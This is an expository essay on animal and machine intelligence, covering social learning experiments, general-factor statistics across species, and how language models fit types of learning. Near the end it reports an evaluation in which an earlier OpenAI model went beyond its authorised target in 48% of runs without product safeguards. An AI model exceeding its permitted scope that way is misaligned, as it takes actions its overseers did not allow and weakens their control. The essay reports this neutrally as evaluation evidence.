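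Freshwater stingrays at the Vienna zoo had to get a piece of earthworm out of a plastic tube. Four that worked alone took between 47 and 61 trials to do this reliably. Six that had first watched a skilled stingray took between 10 and 30, and from the start they more often used the best method, which was to suck at the tube while rippling their fins. The researchers suggested that this was imitation, but no group had watched a different method, so they couldn't rule out simpler explanations.

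Louis Lefebvre, who studies animal behaviour, says in McGill University's *Antisocial tortoises learn from each other* (2010) that "information in the environment is information in the environment", whether or not an animal provides it. Bennett Galef, who works in the same field, more cautiously suggested to the journalist Milius that social and solitary species might learn from others in interestingly different ways. Heyes can accept such differences as long as they lie in how animals take in information. For example, highly social pinyon jays learned to uncover food better after watching another jay than by themselves, while watching made no difference to the less social Clark's nutcrackers.

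Experience can also affect which animals an individual learns from. Zenaida doves from a colony that fed peacefully together learned best from other doves, while those from a colony that fought over food learned best from grackles, another species they fed alongside. The two colonies were not genetically distinct, so the doves had probably learned whom to watch. Lind, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2019) also support Heyes, with a computer model in which associative learning combined with inborn tendencies could account for most kinds of social learning in animals other than humans.

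If Heyes is right, every social learner must also be an individual learner, so the two types are nested. But the nesting then matters less for ranking, because an animal that copies has an extra source of information, and perhaps a habit of attending to it, rather than a further mental ability. A solitary animal with better associative learning might do as well or better if it had others to watch. Godfrey-Smith accepts that on this view his separate class of mimetic creatures would be a bit misleading.

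Heyes's definition of social learning excludes teaching and language, in which one individual adapts its behaviour to inform another. People learn a great deal in these ways, so her argument is strongest for animals and leaves out much of human learning.

### Skills that no animal worked out alone

The case for treating social learning as more than a shortcut would be stronger if animals could learn skills from others that they couldn't learn alone. On 6 March 2024, two teams published experiments designed to show that they can.

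Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab, which gave no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 hours over 12 days, and a third for 72 hours over 24 days, but no bee opened one. In an earlier study with a one-step box, 13 bees in two colonies had learned to open it without a demonstrator. Bumblebees forage for only about eight days on average, so the bees had about as much time as they would ever have in nature.

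The researchers then trained some bees as demonstrators, which took about two days per bee. They had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab because the bees wouldn't touch it otherwise. Fifteen untrained bees each foraged alongside a demonstrator for 30 to 40 sessions, and five of them learned to open the box without ever getting a reward for the first step. Two went on to open ten or more boxes alone.

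All five bees that learned had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose demonstrators made two separate pushes learned. A split this clean would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the difference is suggestive at best. Bridges and colleagues explain it by association. Squeezing puts the first step close to the reward, and a bee following right behind the demonstrator squeezes through too, so it doesn't need to be able to imitate. This explanation fits Heyes's view well. On this account, the bees learned in an ordinary way, but from an experience they would rarely have had without another bee leading them through it.

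van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, set up a kind of vending machine for two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and let it close. The machine then released peanuts. In three months with about 75 balls lying around, no chimpanzee managed it. The researchers next trained one female in each group and let the others watch. Over the following two months, 14 chimpanzees learned the skill.

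Each of the 14 had been close by for at least nine successes before its own first one. The more successes a chimpanzee had seen, the sooner it learned. The researchers estimated that an average female that had seen ten learned at least 5.6 times as fast as one that had seen none. But chimpanzees differed greatly in how much they learned from watching. One named Rachel solved the machine after seeing nine successes, while another, Renate, saw 406 and never solved it.

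Both the demonstrator and the setting changed between the two phases of this experiment. In the second, the machine was fixed to the mesh of the animals' indoor quarters, and an experimenter put out the peanuts by hand. The new setting is unlikely to explain everything, because watching was linked to learning. But that link may partly reflect interest in the machine, since a keen chimpanzee will probably both watch more and practise more.

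The bee and chimpanzee results bear on cumulative culture, in which skills build up beyond what one individual would work out alone. Researchers disagree about how strict the standard should be. The looser one requires only that improvements spread repeatedly by social learning. Homing pigeons meet it. When researchers kept replacing one bird in a pair with a newcomer, the pairs found more efficient routes than fixed pairs or single birds did. The stricter standard also requires a result that no individual could reach in its own lifetime. The pigeons don't meet it, because a single bird could in principle have found the best route. The bees and chimpanzees meet this extra requirement, but their skills did not build up through repeated improvements. Humans designed both boxes and trained the first demonstrators, and neither experiment tested whether the animals would improve the technique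 and pass it on.

Other researchers doubt that apes copy techniques at all. They think all ape traditions lie within a "zone of latent solutions", everything that members of the species could invent by themselves under suitable conditions. A chimpanzee might learn from another ape where to look and what to handle, but not how to do the task. They cite captive apes that worked out nut-cracking without a demonstration.

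The vending machine experiment is some evidence against this view, because 66 motivated chimpanzees failed to find a solution that some of them later learned. It doesn't refute the view, since failing to invent a skill doesn't prove that inventing it is impossible. Bridges and colleagues likewise acknowledge that one bee in a million might solve their box alone. Van Leeuwen and colleagues leave open for later studies whether the chimpanzees copied the technique itself or learned only where to act and on what.

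Copying also helps with skills that an animal could invent on its own. *Chimpanzee culture beyond the conspicuous* points out that an adult chimpanzee may eat several hundred different foods, each with its own feeding technique. Discovering all these techniques alone would take a young chimpanzee years, but it might learn them much sooner by watching others.

### Apes and two-year-olds

Humans might differ from apes mainly in how well they learn from others. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as tracking hidden food, comparing amounts and choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution from a demonstration.

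The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical trials right, and the orangutans about 59%. In the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only about 35%. If humans simply had more of one general intelligence, the children should have been well ahead in both. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have evolved special social skills that appear early and give children access to their culture's knowledge.

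The comparison was not quite even, because humans ran the tests and gave the demonstrations, so the children learned from their own species and the apes from another. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned from chimpanzees, and some of them learned a task harder than most of those the toddlers faced. The children had also spent two years among people who pointed things out to them. These differences may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The results also do not count against Heyes, because children who paid more attention to people would do better in the social tests even if they stored what they learned in the same way as apes.

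### Whether the intelligence belongs to the group

Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, argue that people give individuals too much credit for human achievements. One of Henrich's examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers learned from local people that a fern called nardoo was edible, but they didn't prepare it as the locals did. Nardoo contains a substance that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers grew weaker even though they ate plenty of it. Burke and Wills died where other people lived well, and the only one of their party there to survive was a man the locals took in. The explorers' brains were no worse than the locals', but the locals had learned from earlier generations how to prepare the fern.

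Henrich and Muthukrishna call such a network of minds a collective brain. They think that most new ideas come from lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements, so a group's rate of invention depends on how many people it connects and how accurately they learn from one another. Suppose each learner has a 1% chance of becoming a better boatbuilder than the best of the previous generation. The chance that at least one learner does so is about 10% in a group of ten and over 99% in a group of 500. If the next generation copies the best boatbuilder, which Rogers's snerdwumps don't do, the larger group's boats will improve faster even though its members are no cleverer.

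The same reasoning suggests that a small, isolated group could lose skills, because most copies are a little worse than the original. Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania, where people stopped making bone tools after rising seas cut the island off from the mainland. Some archaeologists reply that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak, and that people may drop a tool because they no longer need it. The arithmetic is sound, but it can't establish how much of the actual loss of skills was due to groups being small and isolated.

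Muthukrishna and colleagues have also proposed a cultural brain hypothesis to explain why some species evolved large brains. As set out in a 2021 letter in Inference, it assumes that larger brains store and manage more information but use more energy, and that more information helps an animal survive. The model gives two routes to a large brain. On the social route, which primates took, larger groups offer more to learn, and animals spend longer growing up so that they can learn it. On the other, animals learn mostly by themselves and grow up fast. Octopuses may be an example, since they live short, mostly solitary lives and, according to the letter, there is very little uncontroversial evidence that they and their relatives learn from each other. In humans, the social route became a runaway process in which more culture favoured larger brains and larger brains held more culture.

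The prediction for primates fits the data well, but nobody had tested the solitary route when the letter appeared. African mole rats provide suggestive evidence, since the solitary species have larger brains than those that live in tight colonies. The model also predicts that brains may shrink when a species turns from individual to social learning, because copying provides the same information with a smaller brain.

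This result counts against ranking social learning above individual learning. The letter also draws on older models that fit the story of the poisoned berries. In these models, inherited behaviour does best where little changes between generations, individual learning where change is very fast, and social learning in between.

The models don't show whether the intelligence that social learning produces belongs to the individual or the group. A rough test is whether the individual keeps the ability without the group. A bumblebee that has learned to open the two-step box can still do so when the demonstrator is gone. The skill is now the bee's, even though the bee could hardly have discovered it alone. A locksmith who learned the trade from a master also keeps the skill. But nobody could split the atom from scratch, and the people who do it rely on specialists and records that no single person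 could replace. That ability belongs to an organized group, and each participant has only a share of it.

Comparisons between humans and other animals, including the one in Dennett's tower, therefore depend on how much of a person's culture counts toward their intelligence. In Herrmann's physical tests, where earlier generations could give the children little direct help, the children and the chimpanzees scored about the same. People who ask how intelligent a language model is must also decide how much to count what it learned from text that millions of people wrote.

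## Whether animals differ in general intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single ranking depends on abilities being only loosely connected across species. Researchers can check this by giving many species many tasks. They borrowed this method from psychologists, who have used it to study human intelligence for more than a century.

### How to extract a general factor

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers describe such patterns with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts another perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help to predict the other.

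Suppose a few hundred people take six tests. A researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests, then finds the weighted sum of the six scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. This sum is the first principal component, and each test's correlation with it is that test's loading. If all the loadings are positive, researchers often treat the component as an estimate of a general factor, or *g*. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside the variation unique to each test. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reports that *g* typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in human test scores. It also predicts school results and job performance better than specific abilities do.

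A figure like 40% is harder to interpret than it looks. If there are *k* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) · r) / k

| Correlation between tests | 3 tests | 6 tests | 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 33% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 45% |

The first component explains 33% of the variance in three uncorrelated tests, but can explain only 27% in twelve correlated ones. The percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tests were used.

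Small samples make such results harder to interpret. *Wild psychometrics*, a study of 20 wild robins in New Zealand, reports mostly weak and statistically non-significant correlations between six tasks. All six tasks loaded positively on a first component that explained over 34% of the variation, but by the formula that requires an average correlation of only about 0.2. With 20 birds, six unrelated tasks would produce a first component of about 30% by chance, though the loadings would not usually all be positive. The researchers ran randomisation tests, which supported their result, and concluded that something like human *g* underlies the robins' performance, which is a lot to conclude from 20 birds.

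### A factor describes a group

The general factor, *g*, describes how the members of a group differ from one another. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that it doesn't measure how general any one member's abilities are. If all the members of a species were identical and brilliant at everything, their scores would not vary, so nobody could extract a general factor. For the same reason, an ability that nearly everyone has adds almost nothing to *g*.

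A general factor within each species doesn't show which species is more intelligent. Suppose three species average 8, 5 and 2 points on a memory task and 2, 5 and 8 on a tool task, and each animal is above or below its species' average by the same amount on both tasks. Every species then has a perfect general factor, but the species with the best memory is the worst with tools. Conversely, if the averages were 2, 5 and 8 on both tasks and the differences within each species were random, there would be a strong factor across the species and none within them. Burkart and colleagues therefore write *g* for a factor within a species and *G* for one between species. Only *G* would support a single scale for animals.

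The evidence for *g* in animals is strongest for mice. In many experiments, with tasks such as learning to avoid a shock, telling smells apart and finding the way through a maze, the first component usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation in performance. Burkart and colleagues report that mice with a high *g* also searched a complicated maze more efficiently and were better at working out by exclusion what a new item meant. Training the mice's working memory raised their *g*.

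The results for primates are more mixed. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks and found a general factor, which they estimated to be 53% heritable. Most of the animals took the tests again two years later, with similar results. But when Esther Herrmann's team reanalysed its own tests of chimpanzees and toddlers, it found two separate factors in the chimpanzees, three in the children and a general factor in neither. Human test scores normally correlate, so the lack of a general factor in the children suggests that the findings may reflect the tests, or the children's age, as much as chimpanzee intelligence. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report a general cognitive structure in pigeons (*Columba livia*).

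A general factor need not come from a single general ability. In a model by van der Maas and colleagues, mental processes start out independent but help one another as a child grows. For example, a good memory helps the child learn words, and knowing words helps the child reason. Scores on different tests therefore become correlated. Another possible explanation is that calm, hungry animals try harder at every task. Researchers have tested this in mice and found that the general factor did not simply reflect fear or anxiety, but few primate studies include such checks.

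### One ability across the primates?

In 2006 Robert Deaner, Carel van Schaik and Valen Johnson pooled laboratory studies of nonhuman primates on nine kinds of task, including getting round obstacles, using tools and remembering where food was. Scores from different laboratories were not comparable, so they used only the primates' rankings within each study. They estimated the abilities that would best explain these rankings. Some genera did consistently better than others, with the great apes doing best, and no genus stood out on one particular kind of task. In 2007 Deaner and colleagues reported that overall brain size predicted these results better than brain size relative to body size.

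The comparison of primate genera across tasks is probably the most direct evidence for *G*, but it leaves some room for doubt. Most genera had taken only some of the tasks, so a genus that is especially good at one kind of task could easily have been missed. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) describes scores rising from lemurs and lorises, our most distant primate relatives, to the great apes, our closest. This may reflect a real difference among primates, or the tests may favour species more like us. Lemurs and lorises see red and green less well than most monkeys and apes and are clumsier with their hands, and primatologists tend to build puzzles for human hands and eyes.

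Observations of natural behaviour avoid some of this trouble. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) used published reports on 62 primate species to count how often researchers had seen each species invent new behaviours, learn from others, use tools, extract hidden food and deceive one another. They corrected for differences in how much each species had been studied. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and one component accounted for more than 65% of the variation. By the formula, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56, much higher than among the robins' tasks. Species with high scores also had larger brains and did better in laboratory learning tests. Reader and colleagues concluded that high general intelligence had evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins,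 baboons, macaques and apes.

A few species supply much of the data. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that in earlier counts by Reader and Laland, three genera (chimpanzees with bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins) accounted for 96% of all recorded tool use. When nearly every other species scores zero, the correlation between tool use and the other measures mostly shows that these three genera do well on all of them. It is weak evidence about whether the other primates can be ranked on a single scale. The categories also overlap, since a chimpanzee that finds a new way to fish for termites is inventing, using a tool and extracting hidden food at once.

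*A Modular Mind?* (2012), by Federica Amici and colleagues, compared seven primate species by combining results from 17 tasks that tested memory, self-restraint and two kinds of reasoning about objects. Some species did better overall, but performance varied as much with the type of ability tested as with the species. Each accounted for 17% of the variation, while differences between individuals mattered little.

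### Self-control in 36 species

In the largest experimental comparison, published in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the first, an animal learned that food was always under a certain cup, then watched someone move the food to another cup and had to resist going back to the old one. In the second, it learned to get food by reaching round the side of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the plastic.

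Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success on the self-control tests. Group size, which should matter if social life drives intelligence, predicted little. If self-control improves with brain size across species from pigeons to apes, it looks like a good candidate for at least one scale on which animals can be ranked.

The relation between brain size and self-control scores depends largely on monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a 2025 reanalysis of the cup task, found that only monkeys and apes did better than the one-in-three success rate expected from guessing. Larger brains were associated with higher scores among them (*p* < 0.01), but not among the other mammals (*p* = 0.71). The analysis of this task included only three bird species, too few to say much about birds in general.

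When other researchers tested more birds, they found some that performed better. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds do as well as great apes despite having much smaller brains. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* notes that parrots, like crows and great apes, are unusually good at giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which most people would call self-control. If parrots do badly with the transparent tube, the task may be a poor measure of self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* also gives reasons to doubt that MacLean's two tasks show how self-control evolved. Stopping one's hand and waiting for a better meal may be different abilities, in which case the study ranked 36 species only on the first.

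### Weak links and uneven animals

The average animal study gives *g* only weak support. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between pairs of abilities within species. The average was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). Scores on one task would typically account for about 3% of the variation in scores on another, which is the square of the correlation. But six tasks with correlations of 0.185 would give a first principal component that accounts for 32% of the variation, a figure that many researchers would report as evidence for *g*. Poirier and colleagues argue for analysing the separate abilities together instead of collapsing them into one component. When they did this with data on related animals, they found genetic links between abilities that a single component would have hidden.

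Their result concerns *g*, not *G*. It can't refute Deaner's or Reader's findings, because species could differ consistently even if the individuals within each species did not. But it does remove the argument that species must differ on a general scale because individuals within a species do.

In 2016 Corina Logan tested great-tailed grackles, the birds whose flexibility Halina found to be a poor guide to their problem-solving. She measured flexibility by how readily the birds changed their preferences, both when learning which colour meant food and when dropping objects into a tube of water to raise floating food. Birds that were flexible in one task were not especially flexible in the other. But Logan tested only six birds, and in a sample that small a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to reach statistical significance, so she could easily have missed a connection as strong as those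 found in people.

The evidence from Clark's nutcrackers is better because the species' ranking changed with the task. Alan Kamil, Russell Balda and colleagues compared nutcrackers with three species of jay on computerised memory tests. The nutcrackers were best at remembering locations, but pinyon jays and Mexican jays were better than them at remembering colours. Hunger, dislike of the apparatus or clumsy pecking could make a species worse at both tests, but would be unlikely to make it best at one and poor at the other. The nutcrackers seem to have a specialised memory for places.

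But an uneven profile doesn't always count against general intelligence. Chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools immediately see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't. Burkart and colleagues attribute this to general learning that has become automatic with practice, so they would expect a species with a lot of general intelligence to contain individuals with different skills. The nutcracker's memory is a better sign of specialisation because the whole species shares it.

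A harder question is why general intelligence would evolve. Learning something new takes time and a brain that uses a lot of energy, whereas an inherited specialisation works at once. They answer that young animals learn from adults, who have already survived, so social learning directs a general ability towards useful things. Social learning also involves much practice alone, so natural selection for learning from others would improve individual learning too. This agrees well with Heyes's view of social learning. Their case for rigid specialisations is weaker where they rely on the story of the digger wasp, which Keijzer showed to be unreliable.

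The journal printed 28 commentaries with the article. Some critics objected that a general factor is a statistical abstraction, so nobody can infer from it that animals have a general mental trait, let alone how that trait evolved. This is a fair objection to the theory, but it matters less for ranking animals, because a school could rank its pupils by average mark without knowing why those who do well in one subject tend to do well in others.

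### Macphail's null hypothesis

In 1985, Euan Macphail concluded that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He meant that they all have the same learning mechanisms and use them equally efficiently. In his view, all of them learn by forming associations, and humans differ because they alone have language. If he was right, a single scale of vertebrate intelligence would be easy to construct, but it would only separate humans from all other species.

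Macphail's argument depends on what M. E. Bitterman had called contextual variables, things other than intelligence that affect a score. When fish failed to get better at repeatedly switching between two options, Bitterman asked whether the cause was their ability or something like hunger, the attractiveness of the reward, or the task's demands on their senses and movements. Macphail thought that nobody had ruled out such causes for any reported difference between species. He also recognized that ruling them all out would be hard, since there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables". Many of his colleagues hated the idea, and two of them called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

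Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, use research on pigeons to examine whether species differ in intelligence. In a matching task, the animal sees a sample such as a circle, then two shapes, and gets food for choosing the one that matches the sample. It could succeed by grasping the idea of sameness or by memorising each display, so researchers then test it with shapes it has never seen. Infant chimpanzees in one study took 816 trials to reach about 85% correct, and stayed at that level through their first 24 trials with new objects. Most early experiments with pigeons either failed to show this ability or had results that could be explained in other ways. In one, pigeons trained on red and green did well with yellow and blue, but to pigeons, yellow looks much like red and blue looks much like green.

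Later researchers changed how many times the pigeon had to peck the sample before the choices appeared. Birds that pecked it once or not at all did badly with new shapes, and birds that pecked it 10 or 20 times did well. Pigeons tend to see the whole display as one picture, and the extra pecks seem to make them treat the sample as separate. In another team's study, pigeons that pecked 20 times still failed, but they had trained with only two shapes, which make just four displays, few enough to memorise. Three shapes make 12 displays, and pigeons trained with three shapes and 20 pecks did as well with new shapes as monkeys that had needed one response and two shapes.

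Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrates differ in intelligence by degree but not in kind. The main difference they accept is how carefully an experimenter has to adjust the conditions before an animal shows an ability. That seems a doubtful measure of intelligence, because the number of adjustments depends on the version of the task the experimenter starts with, and that version usually suits primates. If experimenters first designed the task for pigeons, monkeys might need more adjustments.

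Their practical advice is better. They recommend comparing specific abilities that researchers can define and measure, such as matching, learning an order or remembering past events, and setting aside an overall measure of intelligence for now. This applies the profile view to research, but a supporter of *G* could follow the advice too, because researchers must measure abilities separately before they can test whether those abilities correlate.

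Most specialists now seem to accept half of Macphail's claim. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduced a collection of papers on his hypothesis, covering animals from spiders to parrots. Virtually all the contributors agreed that species do not differ in kind, and most thought that they differ in degree. But agreement that every species can manage a task under some conditions leaves out how easily each one does so. If one person solves a puzzle in a minute and another needs a week of coaching, both have the ability, but the difference would matter to anyone choosing between them.

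Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that there is none, especially when samples are small. Some contributors suggest Bayesian statistics, which can compare how well the results fit "no difference" and "some difference". A tiny study would then be treated as uninformative instead of counting in Macphail's favour.

### Many paths instead of one

Reader and colleagues think general intelligence evolved several times among primates. Others think it also evolved separately in crows and parrots, much as wings evolved separately in birds and bats. Barton and Barrett reject the comparison. They think researchers have taken a list of human abilities, treated it as one ability called general intelligence, and found some of those abilities in other animals.

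As primate brains get larger, the first visual area takes up a smaller share of them, so researchers who study brain size often assume that the rest of the growth is for thinking. But Barton and Barrett point out that much of the rest also handles vision. A macaque's first visual area is 51% as large as a human's, while its later visual areas are only 14% as large. Those later areas help with attention, working memory and judging numbers as well as with seeing. If large-brained primates do well on puzzles that they have to look at and handle, nobody can say how much of their success comes from sharper vision and how much from general intelligence. Barton and Barrett think the question makes no sense, because the brain doesn't separate the two.

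Leadbeater and Thornton want researchers to treat each species as the product of its own evolutionary path. They describe work on fish, whose brains are on average about a tenth as large, relative to body size, as those of mammals and birds, although fish manage comparable mental feats. The researchers suggest that life on land and in the air may simply require more brain for seeing, hearing and moving against gravity. In a model of human ancestors, larger brains evolved because they developed together with traits that raised fertility, with no direct selection for intelligence. Models like this can't show what happened, but they make it risky to treat a large brain as evidence of selection for general ability.

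None of this overturns Deaner's finding that great apes did better than lemurs across nine kinds of task. Scores that rise together still need an explanation, though sharper eyes and better hands may be part of it. The 2025 arguments are strongest against extending the same scale to birds, fish and insects, whose bodies and brains differ so much that a shared list of tasks may not measure shared abilities.

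### What a fair test would need

Schubiger and colleagues name three preconditions for any comparison. Every animal must be able to perceive the task and handle the equipment, and must want to take part. Researchers can easily fail to meet these conditions, even when comparing close relatives. Most male marmosets are red-green colour-blind and most females are not, so a task with red and green cups would produce an apparent sex difference in intelligence. Marmosets also have claws where most monkeys have nails, which can affect how they handle equipment. Mouse lemurs are active at night, so researchers have tested them under infrared light.

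Motivation is harder to equalise, since nobody knows how hungry a fish must be to match a hungry monkey. Bitterman's solution was to vary such conditions instead of matching them. An experimenter can test each species hungry and well fed, with large rewards and small ones. If one species does better at every setting, hunger is unlikely to be the reason. Lea and Osthaus (*In what sense are dogs special?*, 2018) reject both Macphail's hypothesis and a single ranking of species. They recommend concentrating on problems that researchers have posed in several different ways. They compared dogs with other carnivores, other social hunters and other domestic animals, and concluded that dogs are not exceptional.

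The tasks also have to suit species with different ways of life. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020), in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, criticise the many experiments that test whether animals can find food by following a human's pointing gesture. Wild apes rarely tell one another where hidden food is, so failing this test is weak evidence of low intelligence. A battery that included it should also include tasks at which other species beat humans, such as finding seeds stored the previous autumn or telling similar smells apart.

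Even if researchers did all this with several tasks for each ability and species from many branches of the tree of life, they would still have to allow for kinship, since four species of great ape that inherited an ability from one ancestor provide closer to one piece of evidence than four. They could then extract *G* and drop each task in turn to see whether the order of the species changed. If the order stayed the same, it would not depend much on anyone's choice of weights. Results so far suggest that the broad order among primates, from lemurs to great apes, might stay the same. Nobody has comparable scores for a bee, a raven and a chimpanzee, and the first difficulty would be finding a dozen tasks that all three could attempt.

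## How current AI systems fit the types and the scales

Language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, are easier to compare with people than bees or ravens are, because they can take almost any written exam. The leading ones also write software and operate computers. Although their developers know how they were trained, which types of learning they have depends on what one counts as the system.

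### Four ways a language model adapts

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text written by people. The model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and its task is to predict the next piece of text. Suppose a passage reads "the musty berries made them ill", and after "them" the model gives "ill" a probability of 2%. The training program shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability, then moves on to the next word. This stage, called pretraining, is social learning, since the model learns from what people have produced. It also resembles classical conditioning, because the model learns which words predict which.

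In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task such as a programming problem many times. A grader marks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful ones. This is very close to instrumental conditioning, so it counts as individual learning. Natural selection shaped what counts as success for Dennett's Skinnerian creatures, whereas developers choose what to reward in a model.

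The company then releases copies with fixed weights. A copy can still adjust a great deal within a conversation. If a user invents a card game and explains the rules, the model can play by them as long as that part of the conversation remains available to it. The adjustment disappears when the conversation ends. By the definition used for pupils and pea plants, this is responsiveness, although picking up a new game from a few examples looks like learning.

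Many products also have a memory feature, which saves notes from earlier conversations and shows relevant ones to the model when a new conversation starts. The model's weights stay the same, but the model and its notes together behave differently because of those earlier conversations, so the combined system meets the definition of individual learning.

In *A Definition of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) say that developers use very long conversations to make up for AI systems' inability to store new memories. They say this is expensive and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real memory might continually adjust the model's weights.

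The research group Epoch AI tested whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence so far that they do. One game is a narrow test, but most people would expect to play better on their tenth attempt than on their first.

### Culture before experience

The typed accounts put learning from one's own experience before learning from others. A language model learns in the opposite order, first from the writing of millions of people and then from its own practice. It mostly stops learning once it is released.

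A model controlling one of the berry-eating animals might refuse the first infected berry, because people have written that musty food can be poisonous. But suppose the berries had no musty taste, and the model learned that they were harmful only when the animal ate them and fell ill. Without saved notes, it would avoid the berries for the rest of that conversation and go back to the bush in the next one, just as the pure responder did.

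A released copy of an AI system without notes does not have social learning without individual learning, so it does not break the nesting of types. It has socially transmitted knowledge, but it cannot keep what a user teaches it or what it finds out for itself, so its only current type is responsiveness. If the system includes its training, it has had all three types.

Pretraining also fits Heyes's view that learning from others uses the same machinery as learning alone, since the same procedure would work on weather records, which nobody wrote for a reader. The nesting therefore still holds for abilities to learn, but people usually also infer from it that anything with many skills acquired from others must be able to learn. That is true of animals, but a released model can have far more knowledge acquired from others than any animal and be unable to add to it.

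The order of the types also holds if we look beyond the model to the people who wrote its training text, since somebody had to fall ill from musty food before anyone could write about it. A released model resembles one of Rogers's copiers that copied once and never again, so its information gets older unless it can look things up or its developer trains it further. Fridland would still call it intelligent, because past learning meets her criterion.

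### A technology or a general intelligence

If a model's knowledge comes from other people, perhaps the intelligence is theirs. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". They see the models as cultural technologies, which change how people pass on what they know, as writing and printing did. Farrell and his co-author Shalizi repeat the argument in *AI as Social Technology*. They think it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and compare them to libraries and languages, and also to markets and bureaucracies. A market price, for example, reflects what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them knows it all.

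On this view, asking how intelligent a language model is would be like asking how intelligent a library is. Legg and Hutter's definition also excludes libraries.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that it does. They think people should judge AI as they judge one another, by accumulating evidence instead of looking for one decisive test. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They judge that the leading models had already met the first two. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes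 their conclusion that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent".

People who disagree about the intelligence of current AI systems are partly answering different questions, since some ask where a model's abilities come from and others ask what it can do. A model's abilities belong to it even if it learned them from people, just as a locksmith's skill belongs to the locksmith who learned it from a master. A model can work without an internet connection, and olympiad problems are new each year, so it cannot simply look up the answers.

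The comparison with libraries is also weaker for systems that act. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it is allowed to do. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Bureaucracies often exceed their instructions and libraries do not, so Farrell and colleagues' comparison with social institutions fits these systems better than the one with libraries.

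Knowing how a system works is not enough to determine what it can do, just as knowing about calcium signals was not enough to determine what plants can do. So the fact that people built the models to predict text is not enough reason to reject Chen and colleagues' comparison of them with humans. It is a better reason to be careful about the evidence. A strange intelligence, in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's sense, may win an olympiad medal and still lack abilities that a person with a medal would nearly always have, such as remembering last week. Chen and colleagues' tiers are good evidence of general intelligence only if abilities go together in machines roughly as they do in people.

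### One factor among machines

AI models that score well on one benchmark, a standard set of tasks researchers use to compare models, tend to score well on others. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Poirier and colleagues' average correlation for animals was 0.185.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first principal component of the underlying data accounted for about half the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to it all had similar positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. By the formula for unrelated and related tests, a first component that large across dozens of benchmarks corresponds to an average correlation of nearly 0.5.

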